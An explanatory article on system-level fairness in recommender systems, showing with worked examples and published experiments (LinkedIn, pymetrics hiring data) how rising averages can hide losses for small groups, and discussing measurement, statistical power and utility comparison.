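# System-level fairness in recommender systems: when a higher average hides a group's loss

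## How a recommender system chooses what each user sees

A recommender system is software that selects the few items each person will see from a collection too large to browse. Social feeds, online shops, music services and job sites all depend on one. Research on system-level fairness examines how the benefits of such a system are divided among groups of users, and whether that division is acceptable. The question arises because platforms judge changes to their recommenders largely by averages, and an average can rise while some users do worse. How that happens depends on how the system picks items, who adjusts its settings, and what evidence they use. A job site is a convenient example because most people know what they want from one.

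### From millions of postings to one

When a job seeker opens the site, the system has a fraction of a second to choose from perhaps millions of postings, so it works in stages. The first stage, retrieval, narrows these to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates with fast, rough methods, such as representing the person and every posting as points in one space and fetching the postings nearby. Scoring models then assess each candidate more closely. Each model predicts the probability of one outcome for that person and posting, such as a click or an application. Finally, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, adds up the results for each posting, and puts the posting with the highest total at the top.

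Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, a preprint that came largely out of LinkedIn, describe this layout as the one many of the largest technology companies use. Real pipelines have extra steps. At Indeed, a large job site, a filtering step sits between retrieval and scoring, as Wu, Pang and Cai (2024), in *Pseudo-online Measurement of Retrieval Recall for Job Recommendations*, explain. But the extra steps do not alter the basic logic, which Hsu and colleagues condense into a single rule. In a slightly simpler notation than theirs, the system serves item

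$$j^{\text{served}} = \arg\max_{j \in R(x)} \; \bigl[\, \alpha_1 f_1(x, z_j) + \alpha_2 f_2(x, z_j) + \dots + \alpha_K f_K(x, z_j) \,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the system's data on the person, for instance work history and past clicks, and $z_j$ is its data on item $j$, for instance job title and location. $R(x)$ is the set of items that the retrieval stage kept for this person, and $j$ indexes them. $K$ is the number of outcomes that have a scoring model, usually ten or fewer. For each outcome $k$ from 1 to $K$, $f_k(x, z_j)$ is the model's prediction and $\alpha_k$, always positive, is the serving weight. The system multiplies each $f_k$ by $\alpha_k$, adds the results, and serves the retrieved item with the largest sum, which is what "arg max" means. A site that shows a list can sort by the same sum.

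Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieval has kept two postings for one job seeker. The first, at a fashionable company, has a predicted click probability of 0.30 and an application probability of 0.02. The second, a payroll job close to home, has probabilities of 0.12 and 0.06. With a weight of 1 on clicks and 3 on applications, the totals are 0.36 and 0.30, so the job at the fashionable company ranks first. If the weight on applications rises to 5, the totals become 0.40 and 0.42, and the payroll job ranks first. The order changes when one application counts for more than 4.5 clicks. Only this ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles every total without changing the ranking.

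### Training the models and tuning the weights

Engineers train the scoring models offline on logs of past visits, because the logs record the outcomes the models must learn to predict, such as whether a person applied for a job posting the site showed them. For LinkedIn's job recommendations, according to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), an application counts as a positive example and a skip or dismissal as a negative one. Engineers can hold back part of the log and check the model's predictions against it without involving live users.

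An ordinary log can't show which weights in the combined score would work best, because it records only what people did with the postings that the old weights put in front of them. New weights would show different postings, and nobody knows how people would have responded to those. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) write that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, has no correct setting to learn from and can see a setting's effect only in live outcomes. Better predictions don't solve the problem either. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?* warns that an improvement in one model may shrink or vanish once its output enters the combined score. Pinterest partly gets around the lack of data by serving randomly chosen weights to a slice of its traffic and using those records to estimate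 how other settings would have done, but it still runs a live test before relying on the estimate.

That live test is an A/B test. The platform assigns users at random either to the present system (A) or to a changed one (B) and compares what happens. Since chance alone decides who lands where, the two sets of people differ systematically only in the system they get. The average effect is the difference between the two mean outcomes,

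$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is, for example, the mean number of applications per user. If users under B send 2.06 applications on average and users under A send 2.00, the average effect is 0.06, or 3 percent. Everybody may have applied slightly more. Or some people applied a good deal more and others less; the 0.06 fits both.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 of these tests a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. In a set of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. Cases where short-term and longer-term results differ tend to involve quality. When YouTube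 pushed down videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5 percent lower than in the comparison group after three weeks, but higher after three months.

A test can also measure effects on parts of the population, and these may differ from the average effect. LinkedIn replaced the retrieval model for its feed and left the later ranking stages unchanged. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) reports that the number of people interacting professionally each day rose by 0.2 percent across all members. A closely related count of interactions rose by 1.17 percent among members with fewer connections and fewer posts to draw on. The comparison is rough because the measures differ slightly, but these less well-served members gained more, as the engineers had expected. A higher average does not guarantee that result.

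Tuning usually produces one set of weights for all users. Zhou and colleagues explain that listing and testing a separate trade-off by hand for every kind of user and situation is impractical at this scale, when even one global change often takes weeks or months to go from idea to launch. Hsu and colleagues add a legal reason: giving a demographic group its own weights means treating people differently because of their demographics, which discrimination law calls disparate treatment. The system therefore weighs clicks against applications in the same way for a person who wants to look at exciting postings and a person who wants realistic ones.

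### Clicks and applications as stand-ins for being hired

Hsu and colleagues take the real goal of a job recommender to be hiring, rather than clicks or applications, and a site can track this as the rate of confirmed hires. But hires take time, and sites can't observe many of them because employers and applicants often continue by other means after the application. Platforms therefore use clicks as a proxy for interest and applications as a proxy for possible hires. LinkedIn has added another proxy, a "predicted confirmed hire" metric for judging A/B tests before the real hires are known. *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (2021) describes this metric and cautions that ordinary tests on such a metric tend to produce many false positives, because a prediction rarely tracks the true outcome perfectly.

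Clicks and applications do not always show that a recommendation was good. Indeed's engineers point out that people click on a job title because it is novel, and that applying takes so little effort that people apply for jobs they do not fit. More applications may even be a bad sign, if they come from people who have had no success so far. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, notes that people click on what they are shown, so one group's click rate can look healthy even when its members would have preferred the results that another group received.

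Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, work out what exactly the stand-ins miss. In their model of job search, the value of showing a vacancy to a job seeker is

$$\Gamma = p \times p_a \times s$$

where $p$ is the chance of being hired after applying, $p_a$ is the chance of applying, and $s$ is the expected surplus given that the person applies, meaning how far the job exceeds the least attractive one still worth an application. A ranking by predicted applications captures $p_a$ and ignores $p$, so it treats two vacancies alike if the person is equally likely to apply for either, however different the odds of getting them. A ranking by predicted hires captures $p$ times $p_a$ but leaves out how good the job would be.

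Two randomised field experiments with the French public employment service tested rankings of these kinds. The ranking built to approximate $\Gamma$ scored highest on the experiments' measure of welfare. The ranking based on applications was not far behind, so using applications as a stand-in reduced welfare only modestly in that setting. Both rankings clearly beat the service's existing algorithms.

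### What newer designs change

The weighted sum is an old method that has mostly survived recent advances in AI. In 2023 Twitter became the first major social platform to publish its formula, which multiplied predicted probabilities by weights, in a release that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University analysed. Its successor, X, released new code in January 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, had replaced the old hand-written rules. X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

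*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a new transformer that reads up to 1,000 posts a member has previously seen and that raised time spent by 2.10 percent. The transformer improves the predictions, which the feed then combines using weights. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (Girija, 2026), from Google, lists tuning "reward combination formulas" among the things that slow experiments down. The shopping platform Shopee multiplies some predictions together (click probability times purchase probability times price) before weighting and adding the results (*OneRank*, 2026).

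The methods for choosing the weights have changed more. *ACT* (2025) describes a system that searches for new weights on a regular schedule, such as daily, and keeps only settings that stay within preset limits on each metric. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), AI agents propose the settings and A/B tests check them. Pinterest's new system replaces the single global setting with one chosen for each request. It picks from 49 combinations of two weights based on the user's profile and recent actions, and this raised the share of successful sessions, the platform's core measure of engagement, by 0.13 percent. Other platforms replace the fixed combining formula with a learned one. *UMRE* (2025) reports that a learned, personalised combination beat a fixed formula on a short-video platform with over 400 million users, and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou fully deployed the learned combination in *UniRec*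 (2026) after a trial on 5 percent of its traffic.

The most radical designs drop the separate stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents one generative model that produces the recommended videos directly, guided by a reward model that scores its output. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists several deployed systems of this kind, all of which have a training phase that optimizes for some reward. But generative recommenders are mostly used as the retrieval stage of an ordinary pipeline, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Time in the app was about the same as with the old pipeline (+0.01 percent) when users saw OneRec's own top choices, and rose 0.54 percent when a reward model chose among its 512 candidates. A reward that covers several outcomes must also weigh them against each other, so the tradeoff that is explicit in the serving weights has probably moved into the reward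 rather than disappeared.

### Fair to whom, and at what level

Ekstrand and colleagues separate fairness to consumers, who receive the recommendations, from fairness to providers, whose items the system shows. A job seeker can be on either side. On a job board, the job seeker is the consumer and the employer is the provider, but in a search tool for recruiters, the recruiter is the consumer and the job seeker is listed in the results. Fairness to consumers concerns, for example, whether women and men looking for work get comparably good postings. Fairness to the people listed is mostly about exposure, meaning whether the ranking gives them a reasonable chance of a recruiter noticing them. Hsu and colleagues address only fairness to consumers, and grant that a system whose items represent people needs a broader treatment.

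Fairness to viewers can be a property of one part of the system or of the whole. Model-level fairness means that a scoring model is equally accurate, by some stated measure, for every group of users. An auditor can check the click model for this kind of fairness without knowing the serving weights, or even that an application model exists.

System-level fairness means that the final outcomes, after retrieval, scoring and weighting, are distributed among groups in a way that meets a stated rule. Checking it requires measuring group utility, the benefit each group actually receives.

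Brian Hsu, Cyrus DiCiccio, Natesh Pillai and Hongseok Namkoong put the system-level idea into this form in a 2024 preprint, published in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Earlier researchers had shown that a chain of filters can give an unfair result even when each filter is fair. The four added a treatment of retrieval and serving weights together, for users who care about several outcomes and differ in how much they care about each. They say they want to avoid a rise in overall benefit that consists of "a disproportionate gain in the majority group and a drop in minority group".

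## How a rising average can hide a group that loses

An average over all users is also an average over groups of users, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the users and $\Delta U_g$ the change in its group utility, averaged over its members. As long as the shares stay the same, the change in aggregate utility is

$$\Delta U = \sum_g p_g \, \Delta U_g$$

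Suppose a job site has a majority group with 80 percent of its users and a minority group with 20 percent, and both start with a utility of 10 on a common scale. New serving weights raise the majority's utility to 10.5 and lower the minority's to 9.2. The majority's gain adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the average, the minority's loss subtracts 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the average rises to 10.24. A team that looks only at the average sees a 2.4 percent improvement and launches the change, even though the minority group is now 8 percent worse off.

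The minority could have lost a good deal more. If each majority member gains $G$ on average, each minority member loses $L$, and the minority's share is $p$, the average rises whenever

$$L < \frac{1-p}{p} \, G$$

In the example the right-hand side is (0.8 / 0.2) × 0.5 = 2.0, so the average stops rising only when the minority has fallen to 8.0. The smaller the group, the larger the loss that a modest gain elsewhere can cover:

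| Minority's share of users | Minority loss that cancels a majority gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 |

A group that makes up less than about 4.8 percent of users could lose its entire benefit of 10, and the average would still go up.

Platforms usually report changes in percent, and then a group counts by its share of the total benefit rather than its share of the users. If the minority had started at 5 instead of 10, it would have received one ninth of the total. A 5 percent gain for the majority would then have outweighed any minority loss below 40 percent, compared with 20 percent when both groups start level. People whom the site already serves badly therefore have the least effect on the headline figure. (The group shares can also change. If dissatisfied users leave, the average over those who remain may rise for that reason alone.)

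Ordinary tuning tends to raise the average at the minority's expense. Suppose the majority likes exciting postings, the minority wants realistic ones, and a team keeps raising the serving weight on clicks for as long as the average improves. With an 80/20 split, the team will stop only when one more step would harm each minority member four times as much as it helps each majority member. Hsu and colleagues observe that choosing one global set of weights with off-the-shelf optimisation tools also tends to favour what the majority prefers.

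### LinkedIn's experiments, 2020 to 2022

Most published evidence on how often this happens in practice comes from LinkedIn and is now several years old. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) begins with an imaginary website whose ten users each visit once a day. A new feature doubles total daily visits to 20. It might have doubled everyone's visits, or more than quadrupled some users' visits and reduced the rest. For instance, four users might now average 4.25 visits a day and the other six 0.5. Most users can therefore lose while the average rises, if the others gain enough.

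The LinkedIn team then spent over a year analysing thousands of real experiments. Alongside the average, they computed the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and compared it between the two arms of each test. They report that changes with no detectable effect on the average often changed inequality. Some were infrastructure changes that engineers had meant to be neutral. Another was an attempt to promote one feature without hurting the others. It did not hurt them on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

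A rise in inequality does not by itself mean that anyone lost, because everybody can gain while the most active gain most. But if the distribution changes while the average stays the same, some people must be worse off, at least on the metric in question, because any gains must be offset by losses. Strictly, this requires an average effect of exactly zero, and a test can only show that an effect is too small to detect. Saint-Jacques and colleagues also give no count to support the word "often".

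Reviews with the engineers who ran the experiments found that the effects on inequality, both good and bad, were often unintended. A feature that told active job seekers about a new posting within minutes raised engagement among all members, but more among the poorly connected, who were less likely to hear of the job from people they knew. The strength of a person's network mattered repeatedly, but it is not a legally protected characteristic, so an audit by gender or race could miss it. An experiment may also leave out the people who fall behind. If LinkedIn offers a feature only to its moderately and highly active members, and it helps the moderately active, the gap narrows inside the test while the excluded, least active members fall further behind.

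The clearest case of a group losing during an overall gain appears in a later LinkedIn paper, *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022). In 2021 the company ran a broad initiative to make the site more valuable to members, which it measured by how often they visited. The initiative encouraged people to post and helped them build their networks, and it comprised more than 100 experiments over several months. To measure their joint effect, LinkedIn excluded 2 percent of its members from every experiment, a group known as a holdout. The paper reports that between October 22 and November 7, 2021, the initiative significantly raised job views and page views. It also triggered an automatic alert because it moved the averages of men and women further apart on DER, LinkedIn's index of inequality between groups.

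LinkedIn then searched across 15 characteristics, including gender, country, number of connections and recent activity, for groups whose number of visits had responded differently. Among recently active members, men and women responded about equally. Among dormant members, men responded more strongly and women visited less. By January 2022, when all the changes had reached their full audience, the overall gains were larger and the gap had narrowed. The estimates still pointed to a disadvantage for women, but the confidence intervals for dormant men and women now overlapped. Friedberg and colleagues think this was probably due to changes made in the meantime.

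The authors do not treat the pattern as direct evidence that LinkedIn's products are unfair, because men and women may behave differently on the site and existing inequalities in society may shape how they respond. That caution is right about the reason for the difference, but it applies less to the difference itself. The holdout was chosen at random, so a drop in visits relative to it is either an effect of the programme or statistical noise. It is harder to say whether the dormant women were worse off, because visiting less often may have made them miss job leads or may have done them no harm.

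### Averaging over jobs instead of people

A large study of hiring software shows that a separate figure for each group may still not be enough. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play online games and either recommend them or not. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The system selects applicants rather than making recommendations to viewers, but the same problem with averaging applies.

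US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. A group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, so every group passes.

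The results differ when each position is examined separately. Among the positions with enough data to test, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 percent and on Asian applicants in 5.32 percent. Those positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74 percent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

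Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's account for general readers, explains the result with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. In an illustration with invented numbers, the tool recommends 80 percent of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40 percent for finance jobs, and it recommends 60 percent of white applicants for each. If each group applies equally to both kinds of job, both groups have an overall rate of 60 percent, but the finance rate for Black applicants is two thirds of the rate for white applicants.

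At the job site, the average mixed a group that gained with a group that lost, so splitting the result by group was enough to expose the loss. In the hiring data, splitting by group can still hide losses, because each group's own average mixes contexts where it does well with contexts where it does badly. A recommender can have the same problem. For example, women's average utility on a job site might hold steady while women in engineering get worse postings and women in nursing get better ones.

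A somewhat finer breakdown can still hide adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions into broad occupations, nearly all of the adverse impact disappeared again. Only architecture and engineering still fell below the four-fifths line, for Black and Asian applicants. Their count of adverse impact may also be too low, because most applicants did not state their race and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did.

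### How many users it takes to see a group's loss

The obvious remedy is to report every result by group. The difficulty is that a small group supplies little data. Suppose a test has $n$ users, half in each arm, and the outcome has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every group and arm. The estimated average effect is a difference between two means, each over $n/2$ users, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

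A group with share $p$ contributes only $pn$ users, so the variance of its estimated effect is $4\sigma^2/(pn)$. To measure that effect as precisely as the effect on everyone, the whole test must be $1/p$ times as large, which is 5 times for a 20 percent group. Showing that two groups respond differently takes more. The variances of the two estimates add up:

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{pn} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{(1-p)n} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,n}$$

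Suppose a platform needs a million users to measure an average effect to some precision. If a minority makes up 20 percent of users, the platform needs 5 million users to measure the minority's effect equally well. To measure the difference between the minority's and the majority's effects with the same precision, it needs 1 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 6.25 times the original number, or 6.25 million. For a group with 2 percent of the users, measuring the group's own effect takes 50 million users.

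These multiples are for equal precision, but a large loss can be detected with less. The number of users needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. In the opening example, the minority's loss of 0.8 is more than three times the average gain of 0.24, so a test needs only 45 percent as many users to detect the loss as to detect the gain. Losses this large go unnoticed mainly because nobody splits the results by group. If the minority had lost 0.1 while the average still rose by 0.24, detecting the loss would take about 29 times as many users as detecting the gain. Most tests have too few users to detect such small losses.

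Small losses can add up over many launches, which is a reason to run a holdout like LinkedIn's. But a 2 percent holdout gives a noisy comparison, because most of the noise comes from the small held-out group. The variance is about $51\sigma^2/n$, compared with $4\sigma^2/n$ for an even split, so the comparison is about as precise as an evenly split test on 8 percent of the members. This matters for the January 2022 result because overlap between wide confidence intervals is weak evidence that a gap has closed. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

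Assuming equal variances is also optimistic. Friedberg and colleagues found that a typical LinkedIn metric has a spike at zero, for the many members who did nothing that week, and a long tail of very active members. In a small group, a few people from that tail can shift the average.

Checking many groups also increases the risk of false alarms. A test at the usual 5 percent level raises a false alarm in one of every 20 cases where there is no real effect. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, and with 100 it is above 99 percent. LinkedIn was running hundreds of tests a day in 2022, each with several metrics and sometimes more than two variants.

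LinkedIn used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, a result must have a p-value below 0.00005 to count as significant. The correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent, but a test then needs about three times as many users to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting the same effect. A 20 percent group already requires 5 times as many users, so the total is about 15 times. In LinkedIn's simulations of 1,000 tests, about 5 percent of which contained a real difference between groups, its alert system raised no false alarms and detected 74 percent of the real differences. It detected 85 percent of those that were at least 1 percent of the metric's average.

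Bommasani and colleagues used a milder method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and flags the first $k$ results. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5 percent, rather than trying to prevent all false alarms. Without this correction, the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6 percent rather than 10.62 percent. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, since regulators can investigate an individual employer.

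Both corrections protect against false alarms, but neither helps much with losses that a test misses. If the confidence interval for a small group runs from a loss of 9 percent to a gain of 5 percent, the result is "not significant", but a serious loss is still possible. A team that wants to rule out harm should look at the bottom end of that interval.

### Searching for groups that nobody chose in advance

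LinkedIn used a causal tree to find dormant women, a group its alert was not set up to watch. A causal tree is an algorithm that divides users into groups by how they responded to an experiment. It tries every available split, such as dormant against active or few connections against many, and keeps the one with the strongest evidence that the effects differ between the two sides. Then it splits each side again. LinkedIn's version then prunes the tree until the remaining groups' confidence intervals no longer overlap, and re-estimates every effect on data not used to choose the splits. Often no split remains, which Friedberg and colleagues regard as a sign that the method is working, because differences between groups are hard to establish and a team should act only on solid ones.

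Causal trees that keep splitting can be very inaccurate for small groups. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove this for the standard splitting rules, even in a randomised experiment where the true effect is the same for everyone. With no real differences to find, the algorithm picks the split that looks best by chance. Averages over a few people vary most, so that split often lies near the edge of the data and separates a few people from the rest. The estimate for those few may be far off. As the experiment grows, the largest error anywhere in the population can shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, whereas the error of an ordinary average shrinks in inverse proportion to its square root.

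Honest estimation, which sets aside separate data for the estimates, hardly changes this result because the tiny groups remain. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) finds that it often made estimates less accurate in causal forests, which average many such trees, and recommends checking its value case by case. A minimum group size does reduce noise, but it lumps together people who may respond differently. The tree's average error across all users can still be small, because few users are in the badly estimated groups. An engineer who judges the tree by its average accuracy can therefore overlook those groups, which is the same kind of mistake the tree was meant to correct. LinkedIn's result is less exposed to this problem than a deep tree would be, because dormancy and gender define broad groups.

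Many companies use machine learning to predict an effect for each individual and then average the predictions over a group. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average can differ from the group's true effect, even when the data come from a randomised experiment. Training minimises error over the whole population, so errors that cancel overall can remain within groups, and the usual safeguards against overfitting shrink real differences. The paper's test compares the average prediction with the difference in mean outcomes between the group's members in the two arms of the experiment. Subtracting the whole discrepancy can make the estimate worse for small groups, where much of the discrepancy is noise, so the method corrects less when the evidence is weaker. The researchers tried it on experiments from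 an online travel platform. For a group chosen in advance, the difference in means is the safer starting point, and the individual predictions are more useful for suggesting which groups to examine.

Other researchers try to improve the experiment itself. An ordinary A/B test gives half the users the worse version until it ends. Moving users quickly to the version that looks better spares them this, but the experimenter then learns little about small groups. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, prove that protecting users during the test conflicts with learning about each group, and work out the best available compromises. Their algorithm divides users into segments as data arrive, drops a version within a segment once it is clearly inferior, and lets the experimenter set how much loss to tolerate in return for precision. They find that splitting users evenly throughout and focusing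 only on users' welfare during the test are both worse than necessary. The results are mathematical and assume that similar users respond similarly.

Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, some of them at Kuaishou, aim to identify the best version for each subgroup with as few users as possible. Their design guarantees that every version gets a minimum share of trials within every subgroup. But its promise of accuracy is

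$$\sum_x p_x \, P(\text{wrong choice for subgroup } x) \le \delta$$

where $p_x$ is the subgroup's share of users and $\delta$ is the error the experimenter accepts. Size weights have come back in. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, the formula allows a 25 percent chance of error for a subgroup with 20 percent of the users, if the choices for all others are right. For a subgroup with less than 5 percent of the users it guarantees nothing. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee, though Gan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. A limit on the error for each subgroup separately would close the gap, at the cost of a longer experiment.

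### People who lose inside a group that gains

Even a perfectly measured group effect is an average over the group's members, so it can hide losses among them. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) asks what share of people a change makes worse off. Suppose half of the users shown version A apply for a job, and so do half of those shown version B. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have applied under A and led everyone else to apply. The test results would be the same in either case. If each person's responses to A and B were two independent coin tosses, the average effect would be zero, but a quarter of users would apply under A and not under B.

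More data cannot resolve this, because each user sees only one version. The experiment shows how many people apply under A and how many under B, but, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it cannot pair the same person's outcomes under the two versions. Kallus shows that the share of people harmed can be determined exactly only in degenerate cases, essentially when everyone with the same observed characteristics has the same outcome under one of the versions.

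The data do set limits. Let $X$ stand for what the platform knows about a person, and let $\mu_A(X)$ and $\mu_B(X)$ be the probabilities of a good outcome under A and B for people with those characteristics. For a switch from A to B, the share harmed lies between

$$E\bigl[\max\{\mu_A(X) - \mu_B(X),\, 0\}\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad E\bigl[\min\{\mu_A(X),\, 1 - \mu_B(X)\}\bigr]$$

where $E$ is the average over all users. The lower limit counts only the harm needed to explain a fall in the success rate among people of the same kind. The upper limit holds because a harmed person must succeed under A and fail under B, so the harmed can't outnumber either the people who succeed under A or those who fail under B.

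Suppose the overall application rate rises from 50 to 52 percent. From this alone, the share of users harmed could be anything from 0 to 48 percent. Now split the users as before, with the 80 percent majority going from 50 to 55 percent and the 20 percent minority from 50 to 40. The lower limit rises to 0.2 × 0.10 = 2 percent of all users, and the upper limit falls to 46 percent. The split therefore proves that the change harmed some people, which the average could not do, but the range is still wide. The lower limit is the minority's loss multiplied by its share of users, which the majority's gain outweighed in the overall average.

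Kallus applied the method to a job-counselling experiment in France that measured whether people found work within six months. Moving people from a private counselling provider to a public one would have raised the average slightly. The data were compatible with no harm to anyone until the analysis included personal characteristics. Although these characteristics predicted outcomes only weakly, including them raised the lower limit on the share of people harmed above zero by a statistically reliable margin. Some people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing people into a few well-chosen cells can give limits as tight as the full set of characteristics allows.

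An exact figure requires an extra assumption. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) combines several experiments by assuming that the chance of moving from one outcome to the other is the same across populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change raises applications from 50 to 52 percent in one country and from 30 to 44 percent in another. If people who would have applied anyway are equally likely to keep applying in both countries, and the others are equally likely to start, solving two equations shows that 72 percent of the first group keep applying and 32 percent of the others start. In the first country, the change therefore stops 14 percent of all users from applying and leads 16 percent to start. Platforms have plenty of experiments to combine, but users may well respond differently in different countries or seasons, which would make the figure wrong.

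How much of this harm matters is also debatable. Whether a person applies on a given day depends partly on mood and free time, so some people would have applied under A and not under B by chance alone. Kallus's measure counts them as harmed, even if B was no worse for them in any lasting way. This objection applies less to a group's average loss, because chance differences tend to even out over many people. No experiment can identify the harmed individuals, so Kallus suggests starting with the people whose estimated average effect is zero or negative and examining how they differ from everyone else.

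## What a group's utility is and when it can be compared

The example of a minority whose utility falls from 10 to 9.2 takes for granted that a platform can put a number on a group's benefit. Hsu and colleagues build this number from what users do and how much they care about it. If the system shows item $\hat{j}$ to a member of group $g$ with features $X$, that person's utility is

$$U_g(X) = E\Bigl[\,\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^*(g)\, Y_k^{\hat{j}} \;\Big|\; X\Bigr]$$

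Here $Y_k^{\hat{j}}$ is the true outcome, for instance 1 if the person applies and 0 if not, and $\alpha_k^*(g)$ is the preference weight, which is how much outcome $k$ is worth to members of the group. $E$ is the expected value. Group utility is the average of $U_g(X)$ over the group's members. The serving weights affect group utility only through the choice of $\hat{j}$.

The two job postings from earlier illustrate this. For simplicity, assume all users have the same features and the models' predictions are correct. The majority values one application as much as 3 clicks, and the minority values one as much as 8 clicks.

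| | Fashionable company | Payroll job |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Chance of an application | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Utility to the majority (weights 1 and 3) | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Utility to the minority (weights 1 and 8) | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The majority does better with the fashionable company and the minority with the payroll job.

The definition covers a single visit and treats repeat visits as independent, which Hsu and colleagues call a major limitation because one bad experience can drive a person away. It also covers only the top item, since a longer list would require a model of how attention falls with position. It assumes that all members of a group share the same preference weights. Its most demanding assumption is that outcomes depend on features in the same way in every group, so a woman and a man with the same history who are shown the same posting are equally likely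 to click and equally likely to apply. The groups can then differ in their mix of features, but people from different groups with identical features differ only in what they value. The researchers made this true in an experiment on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by shuffling the users' gender labels.

On a real job site the assumption can easily fail. If employers discriminate, two people with the same work history have different chances of being hired from the same posting. The assumption also makes the preference weights hard to find. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes how to learn what users value from a survey or from their past behaviour. But past behaviour cannot reveal differences in values that are assumed not to affect behaviour, so a platform would have to survey people. Hsu and colleagues did not need to, because they simulated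 the differences in their experiments.

### The problem of units

If the site shows everybody the fashionable company, the majority's utility is 0.36 and the minority's is 0.46. The minority appears better off, although it gets the posting it likes less and the majority gets its favourite. The weights show that an application is worth eight clicks to a minority member, but not whether a click is worth the same to members of both groups.

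Weights of 2 and 16 would express the minority's tastes as well as 1 and 8 do, but would double its utilities, to 0.92 and 1.20, without changing anybody's experience. Hsu and colleagues prove that, if the models' predicted probabilities are accurate, serving a group with any positive multiple of its preference weights gives it the highest utility it can get. Every multiple picks the same items, so a record of which items a group prefers can't determine which multiple is right.

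The choice of multiple can still change what the platform does. With an 80/20 split and the original weights, average utility is 0.38 for the fashionable company and 0.36 for the payroll job. Doubling the minority's weights raises the averages to 0.472 and 0.480, which puts the payroll job ahead.

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn people's separate rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. A platform that wants to compare groups needs a basis for those comparisons, and there are several candidates.

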